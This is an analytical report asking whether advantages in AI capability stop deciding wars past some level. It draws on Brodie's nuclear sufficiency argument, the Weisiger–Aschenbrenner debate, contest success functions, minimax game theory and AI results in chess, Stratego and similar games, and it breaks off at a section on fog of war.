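# Is there a level of AI capability beyond which more stops deciding wars?

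## The question and where it comes from

A country with more tanks, better aircraft or better officers than its rival can usually expect to do better in a war, and better still as its lead grows. Nuclear weapons are the standard exception. Strategists have argued since 1946 that beyond a certain number, extra warheads add very little. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question in a less tidy form. Armies have begun to use systems that reason and plan, and nobody has settled whether a large lead in such systems would let one state defeat another more or less at will, or whether further improvement would stop deciding wars past some level of capability.

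### Brodie and the bomb

The nuclear argument comes from Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima. He stopped studying sea power within days, according to Air Force Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), and began work on *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). In *Implications for Military Policy*, one of his two chapters, Brodie (1946) reasoned that a state gains nothing by destroying an enemy's cities if it must expect to lose its own in return, because no victory would be worth that loss. A good chance of retaliation is enough, or even the attacker's belief that there is one. Under those conditions, he wrote, "It would make relatively little difference if one power had more bombs". In his other chapter, he argued that if 2,000 bombs are enough for either side to wreck the other's economy, it hardly matters that one side has 6,000 and the other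 2,000. He concluded that armed forces, whose chief purpose had been to win wars, now existed to avert them.

Tanks and aircraft differ from atomic bombs because they fight each other. The side with more tanks destroys the enemy's faster and loses fewer of its own, so it becomes safer as its lead grows. An atomic bomb aimed at a city does not stop the enemy's bomb from arriving. Brodie argued that even a strong air defence might shoot down nine out of ten attacking planes and still fail to save the cities.

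Two details of Brodie's argument carry over to AI. First, he thought that a state able to use the bomb without fear of retaliation would find aggression more attractive, so the ceiling he described came from the victim's ability to hit back, not from the bomb's power. Second, he applied the idea to quality as well as to numbers, and his remark about quality is closer to the AI question than his famous one about numbers. He wrote that a big technical lead in the aircraft and rockets that carry the bombs could matter a great deal, but only "up to a certain common level", after which further development might matter little.

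A Hoover Institution review credits the book with setting the mainstream of American nuclear thought for seventy years, but disputes two of its premises, that one bomb can destroy any city and that defence is impossible. If defences can blunt an attack, extra bombs and interceptors become useful again.

### Four ways AI could add military power

In this report, "intelligence" means the ability to reason, predict, plan and invent, and "information" means secret knowledge about an enemy. The comparison with bombs is imperfect, because extra bombs stop mattering once a country has enough to destroy its enemy's cities, while there may always be a better plan or another weapon to invent. If there is a level beyond which more machine intelligence stops deciding wars, that limit probably has to come from things that good reasoning cannot supply or speed up.

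People usually name four limits on what better AI can do in war. Fog is what a commander does not know about the enemy, the terrain and his own forces. Friction is everything that makes execution slower and worse than the plan. The other two are the time and material it takes to produce weapons, and the enemy's ability to adapt. Any of these might reduce the value of further improvement without ever bringing it to zero, which is a weaker claim than saying that more capability stops deciding wars beyond some level.

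How much these limits matter depends on what the AI is doing. Its most obvious contribution is better decisions, meaning better plans made with the same forces and information. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools helped them synthesise information, rank targets and put together strike packages, the combinations of aircraft and weapons used in an attack. The same article lists Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela as places where armed forces have used AI in real operations. It is hard to tell from outside whether the resulting plans were better than a human staff would have made, or only quicker.

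Speed is a separate gain, and the one that armies seem keenest on. Tucker (2026) described one American effort in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. For *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles that Chinese military journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. They found a steady interest in using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, but caution that journal articles may not match what the army does in practice. Fast decisions can also be bad ones. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can check them.

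Anyone who has a trained AI model can also run as many copies of it as the available computers allow, whereas a capable staff officer takes decades to train and can be in only one place at a time. Copying increases the number of decision-makers, even if none of them has better judgment than a good major. The US Marine Corps is trying out a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) for battalions and smaller units, partly for moments when they lose contact with higher command. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, relays this example from a US Government Accountability Office review of ten military AI projects.

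The last route is invention, in which AI designs new weapons or new ways of making them. It is the hardest of the four to judge because the evidence so far comes from neighbouring fields. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself, with human researchers still in control. But this is software research, where experiments need a computer and no proving ground. Somewhat closer to weaponry is the search for software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings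 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's restricted security model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

### Two opposed answers

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, would help a military very much. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that war is so competitive that "even a perfect intelligence" would find few easy strategic victories. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even the best possible player loses some of the time. New weapons lead to countermeasures, as drones in Ukraine have led to jamming and netting, and a side that keeps losing its best machines has to keep replacing them. He thinks the gains against an advanced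 military without AGI would be real but smaller than people assume. He expects armies that don't adopt AI at all to fall further behind, and he considers cyberattack the most plausible area for a large advantage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the opposite view. *Situational Awareness*, which he published in June 2024, includes the heading "Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage" in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. By superintelligence he means roughly what this section calls superhuman AI, which outperforms the best humans at nearly all the mental work that war requires. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's aims on a rival at acceptable cost. The strength of his wording varies. In some places he writes that a lead of one to three years "could" be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage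 over Iraq in 1991, and in others that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance" over those without it.

The mechanism he proposes is research by billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would fit a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce the results in enormous quantities. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions" that might slow this down, but replies that a decisive advantage would not require godlike advances. He also thinks the leader could probably disable a rival's nuclear forces, which would remove the condition Brodie's argument depends on.

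Weisiger and Aschenbrenner are partly arguing about different things. Weisiger names only two ways in which AGI would outperform people: better decisions and faster ones. He includes wonder weapons under speed, and says that, almost by definition, one cannot predict what they would look like. Aschenbrenner rests most of his case on copies and inventions. A reader could accept everything Weisiger says about the difficulty of outwitting a competent general and still believe that an army with weapons from several decades ahead would crush him. Another could accept Aschenbrenner's billions of scientists but doubt that their designs would reach the battlefield in time. Neither author has direct evidence. Weisiger generalises from wars in which people commanded both sides, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a surge of research and industrial growth that has not yet happened.

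Much policy depends on which of them is closer to the truth. Weisiger concludes that governments that share his view would have little reason to race for AGI in secret, or to attack a rival that was about to get it. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, and that arms control would be very unstable while the race was close.

### What it means to decide a war

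People disagree partly about what counts as winning. Soldiers and scholars commonly divide war into four levels, and an advantage at one level may not carry over to the next.

The tactical level is the fighting itself, such as an assault on a well-prepared defensive line. Weisiger allows that an AGI might find the way through such a line with the smallest losses, but the attacker would still lose lives and equipment. The operational level concerns campaigns, in which commanders arrange many separate actions to serve a larger goal. Deciding which of several thousand targets in Iran to strike, and in what order, was operational work.

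At the strategic level leaders choose how to use their forces to win the war as a whole. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans misled the Allies about where the main blow would fall and sent it through the Ardennes, at the risk of losing the attacking army if French and British generals caught on in time. An AGI could perhaps have identified this as the best available gamble, he writes, but it would have remained a gamble. (The levels blur at the edges: one could just as well file the 1940 plan under operations.)

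The political level is about what the war is for. As Weisiger points out, the United States did not lack military capacity in Afghanistan or Iraq, but it could not impose the form of government it wanted. So anyone who claims that AI would be "decisive" needs to specify at which level. Superhuman AI might make a state nearly unbeatable in battle but no better at governing a hostile population.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

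AI has not reached the level that either author is writing about, but it is improving quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks, while models are weaker on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI does far worse on real research work than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

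Military work falls on both sides of that line. A computer can check fairly quickly whether a piece of software has a flaw, and recent gains have been largest in software. Whether a campaign plan was sound may take months to find out, and historians may still disagree about it decades later. Official labels don't show how capable AI is at either kind of work. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office because the president had directed a change in federal terminology, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

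## Diminishing returns, ceilings and sufficiency are different claims

People who doubt that AI will decide wars often argue that beyond some point more of it won't help much. They may mean that returns diminish, so that each further unit of capability improves the outcome by less than the one before. They may mean that the leader's chance of success has a ceiling below certainty, however good its AI becomes. Or they may mean that the weaker side can have "enough to deny", which is enough capability that no rival can beat it decisively, however far ahead that rival is. Brodie made this third claim about atomic bombs, and it is the only one of the three that would let a country losing the AI race feel safe.

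Weisiger makes all three claims without separating them. His example of a perfect player who still sometimes loses describes a ceiling, while the modest gains he expects over an army without AGI are closer to diminishing returns. He also thinks well-supplied defensive positions would become even harder to take once the defenders use advanced AI too. If that effect were large enough, the defenders would have sufficient capability to deny attackers those positions.

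"Enough to win" is a different level, beyond which more capability no longer improves the leader's own outcome. An army that can already overrun its neighbour in a week may gain little from being able to do it in a day, but the neighbour still loses. So more AI may make no difference to a war either because the weaker side is safe or because it is already beaten.

### What a lead buys

Economists study these questions with contest success functions, formulas that turn the strength of two rivals into each one's chance of winning. *Economics of Conflict* compares them to production functions, which relate a firm's inputs to its output. The most common one, according to Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, is the ratio form that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the competition for favours and privileges. If a is the leader's capability and b is the rival's,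 the leader's chance of winning is

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m sets how much a lead affects the odds. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so 200 against 100 gives the same odds as 2 against 1. Reducing an army's AI, or a whole army, to one number is a drastic simplification, but it is enough to show how the claims differ.

| Leader's capability against rival's | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 1 with a 60% cap |
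|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 53% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% | 58% |
| 100 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% | 59.8% |

When m = 1, a lead of 2 to 1 gives the leader a 67% chance of winning, 10 to 1 gives 91% and 100 to 1 gives 99%. Returns diminish, because going from equal capability to double the rival's adds 17 percentage points, while going from nine times to ten times adds less than one. But the leader's chance has no ceiling below 100%, so the weaker side's chance can keep falling toward zero. A tenfold increase in a 10 to 1 lead adds only eight points to the leader's chance, but it cuts the weaker side's chance from about 9% to 1%.

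A larger m makes a given lead more valuable. It also changes where returns start to diminish, as *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) shows. Returns diminish from the start if m is 1 or below, but if m is above 1, a side that is far behind gets increasing returns at first. If m is 3, for example, returns increase until that side has about 79% of its rival's capability and a one-in-three chance of winning. In every case, returns start to diminish before the two sides are level, so a leader in this model always faces diminishing returns.

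The extreme case is the most useful for distinguishing "enough to win" from "enough to deny". Hirshleifer points out that the standard Lanchester equations of combat, the source of the square law, behave like the ratio form with an infinitely large m, so the side that is stronger after adjusting for quality is certain to win. A 1% lead is then enough to win and any capability beyond it adds nothing, but the weaker side has no chance.

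Hirshleifer did not think that the ratio form suited every war. It implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything, and it puts the steepest gains below the point of equality, whereas he thought that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. So he proposed a difference form, in which the chance of winning depends on a minus b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)))

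Here k serves the same purpose as m, and returns increase until the two sides are level. He expected the ratio form to fit clashes on a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit wars with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Those conditions seem closer to most wars.

The two forms give different results when everyone's AI improves. If one side has 100 units of capability and the other 50, and both improve tenfold, the leader's chance of winning stays at 67% under the ratio form with m = 1. Under the difference form with k = 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in his examples, it rises from 88% to near certainty, because the gap has grown from 50 units to 500.

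The difference form leaves something for a side that gives up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a contestant who values the prize at a quarter of what the other does chooses not to fight and still keeps 6.7% of it. He suggests this is because locating and extracting all the spoils takes resources. That share is not enough to deny the stronger side victory, because it shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two sides widens.

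Nobody knows which curve, or which value of m, would describe a war between AI-equipped armies. Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates these functions even for past wars. The main data set covers battles from 1600 to 1989. Most of them are from the Second World War, for which it records only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so the difference form can't be tested on those battles. Jia and Skaperdas cite an analysis by Hwang in which the ratio form fitted seventeenth-century European battles. They also cite Rotte and Schmidt, who found that a leadership advantage raised an attacker's chance of winning a battle by about 45 percentage points, while technology had no clear effect. Leadership is probably the closest measure in such data to what better AI decisions would provide. The historians who scored leadership knew who had won, which could have biased their scores,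 but Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that the bias was not severe.

### A ceiling is not protection

The formula has a real ceiling only if something is added to it. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, add luck. With probability q, the two sides' efforts settle the battle through the usual function, and otherwise a fair coin toss does. If q is 0.2, the leader's chance of winning can never pass 60%, because it wins at most all of the 20% of battles that capability settles and half of the rest. As the last column of the table shows, a lead of 100 to 1 then gives the leader hardly a better chance than a lead of 10 to 1.

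The weaker side is better off with the cap, but it still loses three battles in five against a much stronger opponent. Few governments would feel safe with those odds if one such battle decided whether the country survived. A ceiling limits the leader's chance of winning, but the weaker side has enough to deny a decisive victory only if the leader's chance of one is close to zero.

People could also mistake a defender's advantage for enough capability to deny an attacker victory. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the ratio form that gives one side's capability extra weight. Suppose each unit of the defender's capability counts three times. An attacker then needs a lead of 3 to 1 for even odds, and at 10 to 1 its chance of winning is 77% instead of 91%. At 100 to 1 its chance rises to 97%, so a large enough lead still overcomes the defender's advantage.

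They also review versions that allow a draw, which is enough for a weaker state because it only has to avoid being conquered. A draw can be treated as a win for a third contestant, "Nature", whose strength is fixed. If Nature is as strong as the weaker side and m = 1, the war ends in a draw a quarter of the time when the lead is 2 to 1, and about 1% of the time when it is 100 to 1. The weaker state's protection therefore shrinks here too, because the leader's strength keeps growing while Nature's does not.

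None of these formulas contains a threshold in the weaker side's own capability, b. Suppose a country has twenty missiles that an enemy cannot find, and the enemy would not accept the loss of even one city. Then the enemy's chance of imposing its aims without losses it would refuse to accept is near zero, whether its lead in everything else is 2 to 1 or 1,000 to 1. The outcome depends on whether b has passed the threshold. So evidence that the leader gains little from more AI cannot by itself establish that the other side has enough.

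### Returns per what?

Whether returns diminish also depends on which input one measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in computing power doubles a system's military capability. A state with 1,000 times its rival's computing power then has eight times the capability and, with m = 1, an 89% chance of winning. An analyst who plotted victory against computing power would find an exponent of about 0.3 and report steeply diminishing returns, while one who plotted it against capability would find an exponent of 1. Returns per dollar would also depend on prices, rising if chips got cheaper and falling if the buyer had to bid up the price of scarce electricity.

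Returns to capability can rise even as benchmark scores flatten. If a system gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, it completes a task of fifty steps, all of which must succeed, about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Those last nine points may matter far more than all the points below them, so an observer who saw scores flattening near 100% could wrongly conclude that further progress no longer mattered.

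Jia and Skaperdas note that the ratio form turns into the difference form if one takes the logarithm of capability, which amounts to counting its doublings. With m = 1, the same contest has diminishing returns throughout when capability is measured directly, but increasing returns up to the point of equality when it is measured in doublings. Ceilings and thresholds don't depend on the scale in this way. If the leader's chance of winning can never pass 60%, that limit holds whether capability is measured in dollars, chips or test scores.

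Small gains can matter a great deal when the two sides are nearly equal. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) uses the difference form to model how power concentrates within countries. In this form, extra power is worth most to closely matched rivals. The ratio form has a similar property when its exponent, m, is large. If m is 10, a 10% lead gives a 72% chance of victory. A government might therefore be right to spend heavily on an improvement that looks trivial on a chart.

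### Small edges over a long war

Most wars consist of many engagements, and repetition favours the better side. If that side has a 60% chance of winning each engagement, it wins a majority of 11 engagements 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Even a 52% chance in each engagement gives it a 90% chance of winning a majority of 1,001.

The effect is just as strong if victory requires a margin. Suppose a war ends when one side has won five more battles than the other. With m = 1, a lead of 2 to 1 gives a 67% chance of winning each battle and a 97% chance of winning the war, the same chance that m = 5 would give in a single battle. Under the capped function, a leader held to just under 60% in every battle would still win about 98% of wars that required a margin of ten.

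These figures assume that the battles are independent, which is often false. If the leader has misjudged the enemy's willingness to fight, it carries the same error into every battle, and repetition does not average it out. Some campaigns also depend on very few decisions, as the one in France in 1940 did, so repetition adds little or nothing to a 60% chance of success on each.

Battles also change what both sides do next. Deng and colleagues model contests in which victory takes many successes, and they mention the war between Russia and Ukraine as one where individual battles rarely settle the outcome. An early win, even a lucky one, discourages the loser. In their tug-of-war model, where a side must build up a certain lead to win, the side that is behind eventually all but stops trying, even when the finish is still many battles away. They attribute this to rules under which every past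 win keeps its value. If there is always some chance that the contest will reset to the start, leads remain reversible and both sides keep fighting. Whether AI advantages last or reset therefore matters at least as much as their size.

Hirshleifer's later work extends the point from battles to the survival of states. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) argues that each success makes further success easier, so one power is likely to dominate in the long run unless "decisiveness", the degree to which superior force turns into superior results, is fairly low. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) similarly concludes that rivals with no authority above them can go on coexisting only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly and each side has enough income to stay viable. Diminishing returns can therefore help weaker states survive if they are steep enough, but they don't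 guarantee survival, and they aren't enough for a state too poor to keep going.

However, Hirshleifer (1991) observes in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle. The richer side pulls further ahead only if conflict is decisive enough. A state with ten times its opponent's AI capability may not bring ten times as much to a war that the opponent cares about more.

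### Three questions for any proposed limit

Fog, friction, production and adaptation may each hold back a state with superior AI, but whether they mean that some level of AI capability is "enough" depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Does the limit bind the leader whatever its lead? A defender's advantage of three to one does not, since a large enough lead overcomes it. The coin toss does, at least within a single battle.
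2. Does it protect the weaker side? Mud slows both armies, and may do more harm to the one with fewer trucks. A shortage of missiles might delay the leader's victory by a year without changing who wins.
3. Can more intelligence loosen it? In the capped function, better AI might do more than raise a. If it also removed some of the luck, so that capability settled half of all battles instead of a fifth, the ceiling would rise from 60% to 75%.

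The last question is usually the hardest, because past wars show only how limits worked when people did the thinking on both sides. The twenty hidden missiles are enough for denial only while they stay hidden. If a rival's AI learned to find them, the threshold would move or disappear, possibly without the owner knowing.

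## Why a perfect strategist can still lose to an unpredictable opponent

A plan succeeds or fails depending on what the enemy does, and the enemy can make that hard to predict. Weisiger rests much of his case against a decisive AI lead on this point. Game theory, the mathematics of contests in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, makes it possible to calculate how much unpredictability is worth. Weisiger argues in four steps:

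1. War is so competitive that adversaries quickly learn to avoid being predictable. They adopt what game theorists call mixed strategies, which means that they leave the choice between several options to chance, with set probabilities.
2. Against such an opponent no plan guarantees victory, because a plan that beats one of the opponent's options may fail against another.
3. Even perfect play therefore loses a significant share of the time, and its victories still have a cost.
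4. A real military AI would not be perfect. Current systems solve hard problems and then fail at basic ones, so a motivated enemy could look for blind spots and exploit them.

He concludes that even an AI that clearly outperformed people on average would have fewer chances to make dramatic gains, and more unexpected failures, than people assume.

The first step is a claim about how armies behave, and Weisiger grants that generals sometimes fail to adapt, as they did in the First World War. The second and third steps are close to a mathematical theorem, except for the word "significant". How often a perfect player loses depends on the contest, and the theorem does not imply that it happens often. The fourth step has nothing to do with randomness and needs its own evidence.

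### What a coin toss can guarantee

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers contests between two players who each have a finite number of options, and in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Under the theorem, every such contest has a game value. One player can guarantee gaining at least that much on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more. When players choose in secret, they usually have to randomise to get this guarantee. It holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, as long as he doesn't know which option has come up this time.

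Suppose an army can attack along a northern or a southern route, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. An attack succeeds 90% of the time on the unguarded route and 20% on the guarded one. If the defender chooses which route to guard by tossing a fair coin and hides the result, an attack on either route succeeds 55% of the time, the average of the two, however skilled the attacker is. The attacker can also guarantee 55% by tossing a coin to choose his route, so 55% is the value of this game.

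If the defender prefers the north and guards it 70% of the time, an attacker who has noticed this goes south and succeeds 69% of the time. An attacker who guesses the preference wrongly and goes north succeeds only 41% of the time. A clever attacker can thus raise their chance of success 14 points above the game value, but only because the defender is predictable.

Reasoning helps an attacker exploit a predictable defender, but against one who randomises well, the attacker can exceed the game value only by getting information about the defender's actual choice or by changing the game. An attacker who can see which route is guarded succeeds 90% of the time, however carefully the defender randomised. If scouts identify the guarded route correctly three times in four, the attacker's chance is 72.5%. Weapons that raised the chance of success on a guarded route from 20% to 50% would change the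 game itself, raising its value from 55% to 70%.

In the original game, more intelligence stops helping either side once each knows to toss a coin. That level is "enough to win" for the attacker but not "enough to deny" for the defender, who still loses 55% of the time.

But the right odds are rarely fifty-fifty. If the northern route is mountainous, so that an attack there succeeds only 60% of the time even when nobody guards it, the defender should guard the south about 64% of the time. That limits the attacker to a 45% chance of success, whereas an attacker facing a defender who tossed a fair coin could succeed 55% of the time by going south. So a defender needs some intelligence to choose the right odds, and with millions of options instead of two, nobody can work them out exactly.

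### When both sides play almost perfectly

Both chess players can see the whole position, so a perfect player would not need to randomise. But chess also has a game value, and correspondence chess gives some idea of what happens as both sides approach it. Players have days to think about each move and may consult chess engines, programs that play far better than any human.

Draws made up 26% of games in the first world correspondence chess championship final, which ran from 1950 to 1953, 54% in the sixteenth, which ended in 2004, and 93% in the thirtieth, which ended in 2019, according to the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The thirty-third final had 126 draws and 10 wins, and all ten wins came about because a former champion died during the event (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the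 thirty-fourth final had finished, all of them draws (Tani 2026, the next edition of the same report). Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at about 98% in many tournaments and attributes it to the tools that players use. Organisers are now trying out a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw.

These results suggest that chess is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. They are also the closest example in games of "enough to deny", because a player with a good engine and enough time seems able to avoid losing to anyone. But the finalists probably all use similar engines, so the finals don't show how much weaker a player could be and still draw. In the 32nd final, one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games, and only four other games had a winner.

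### How much material can better play replace?

Odds games test the opposite case, in which one side plays far better but starts with fewer pieces. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has versions trained to play without some of their pieces. Starting without a knight or rook loses against perfect play, so these versions win because their human opponents make mistakes.

The first result below is from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The Benjamin score is from a forum thread, Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and both Nakamura scores are from Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The last two rows are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A draw counts as half a point.

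| Engine starts without | Speed | Opponent | Date | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes each | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 2024 | 15–3 |
| Knight | Slow | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | January 2025 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | By mid-2025 | 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Mid-2025 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes each | 17 players, no grandmasters | November 2025 | 22–9 |
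| Queen (human lacks a knight) | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | By March 2026 | 14–20 |

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its engine is evenly matched with a strong grandmaster when it starts without a knight, and with an international master, the title one step below, when it starts without a rook. By the traditional count, each side starts with 39 points of material, with a knight worth 3 and a rook 5. Better play therefore makes up for about 8% of the army against a strong grandmaster and 13% against an international master. These percentages are rough, because the traditional values suit the end of a game better than the beginning.

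In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, the engine can give up more material and still win. Playing without one of its rooks against grandmasters in the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Xiong was the only player to beat it when it gave up its queen for a knight, although strong players had played more than 400 games at the slowest pace allowed. The Leela Chess Zero team expects the engine's results to get worse with every extra minute on the clock. Some of its advantage therefore comes from speed, and a slower contest would remove much of that.

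In Jerusalem, players who started a rook ahead of the engine won only when another engine rated their moves at least 97% accurate, and some lost with 92%. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The engine avoids exchanging pieces and keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. Kaufman, who helps run the odds project, considers avoiding exchanges sound against any opponent, because having eight units against nine is better than having four against five.

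The odds games are evidence against Weisiger's first step. The engine would lose these games if both sides played perfectly, yet it usually beats good players. Knowing that a winning line existed did not help the humans much, because they still had to find it during the game.

### Games with hidden information

Stratego is closer to the contests Weisiger has in mind. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what the enemy's pieces are mainly by fighting them. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) matched their program, Ataraxos, against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85%. That is remarkable because strong play in Stratego involves so much randomness that a competent player beats a top one more often than in chess, and margins between the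 best humans are very thin. Ataraxos then beat visitors 38–2 at the world championship in August 2025.

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, report that their program, Obscuro, beat the top-ranked human of August 2024 by 16–4. They explain that a player who never randomises lets the opponent learn his habits and exploit them. Even a player who follows the ideal mixed strategy will sometimes lose, they add, and could lose to someone who moves at random, although Obscuro beat a random opponent 1,000 times in a row. They also found that doubling Obscuro's thinking time still helped at longer time limits, but by less. Obscuro scored 56.4% against a copy of itself when it had an eighth of a second per move and the copy had a sixteenth,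 and 52.3% when it had sixteen seconds and the copy had eight.

Generals.io adds an economy. Players expand across a map covered by fog of war, build up armies and try to capture the enemy's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that had beaten the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18 by 20 September 2026.

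These three games are roughly symmetric, so a perfect player would score about 50% on average against any AI. The human champions scored 15% in Stratego, 20% in Fog of War chess, and 26% and 36% in Generals.io. All of them had experience with games that punish predictable play, and some had time to study the program. Niemeijer played his twenty games over three weeks, knowing that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and Obscuro's opponent had a night to analyse the first ten games. Being unpredictable evidently protected them much less than is possible according to the theorem.

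Weisiger is right about single games, though. The best human beat the Generals.io program in about one game in four, and a government might hesitate to start a war with a one-in-four chance of losing. Such losses matter less over many encounters, because the better side is more likely to come out ahead overall.

Some evidence also supports the blind spots in his fourth step. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions that defeat strong AIs but not relative newcomers. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports on a study of Nim, a children's matchstick game with a known solution. The study found that learning patterns was not enough to train an AI to play such games. But an opponent has to find the blind spot first, and Niemeijer apparently didn't find one he could use.

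### From board games to war

Games are simpler than wars. The players know all the rules and every legal move, their pieces always go where they are sent, and the two armies normally start equal. A program can also practise almost without limit. The simulator for Generals.io runs more than 40 million turns a second on a single graphics chip, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Nobody has one for a war. That should reduce the AI's advantage, but human generals also get very little practice at major wars.

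War is not purely a contest in which one side loses what the other gains. Both sides may prefer a bad peace to a ruinous victory, and the minimax theorem then doesn't give the whole answer. The game value is also an average, whereas a state fights any particular war once.

Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee holds only for an army that plays well, and real armies have doctrines, favourite generals and politicians to satisfy. A commander would struggle to justify leaving a capital's main approach unguarded because of a coin toss. These pressures make an army predictable, which a better reasoner can exploit. The 1991 Gulf War is the usual example of an army whose mistakes led to heavy losses. The weaker side could easily reduce the problem by letting a modest AI, or even a die, choose between plans that its staff consider about equally good. This would hide its preferences, but it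 would not improve a poor set of plans.

A more serious problem for Weisiger is that the game value may heavily favour the stronger side. If an attack succeeds 95% of the time on an unguarded route and 85% on a guarded one, a defender who randomises perfectly still loses nine times in ten. His conclusion holds only if the game values of real wars are fairly even, at least between capable armies. He supports this with evidence that well-prepared defences are hard to break through, but that difficulty comes from firepower and terrain, which unpredictability can add to but not replace.

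The weaker side may also not know all the options. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, advanced AI will propose strategies that seem as alien to commanders as Ulysses Grant's plan did to William Sherman, "opaque, counterintuitive, yet possibly decisive". DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo similarly played moves that experts found strange. Human players later improved by breaking with tradition in the same way, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), so the surprise was partly temporary.

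In the two-route game, suppose the attacker's AI discovers a third route on which an unguarded attack also succeeds 90% of the time. A defender who has never considered that route will leave it open, so the attacker can use it without any scouting. Once the defender knows about it, he can place his one guard force on one of the three routes at random, which lowers the attacker's success rate to 67%. That recovers most of what he lost to surprise, but the rate is still above the original 55% because he has more to guard with the same troops. An AI that invented new weapons could add options in the same way.

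## Fog: what better reasoning cannot supply

In the two-route game, the attacker could not work out which route was guarded, however long it thought, because the defender had chosen by tossing a coin. Commanders face many questions that they cannot answer by reasoning alone, and soldiers still call the resulting uncertainty fog, an image the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used in *On War* (1832).

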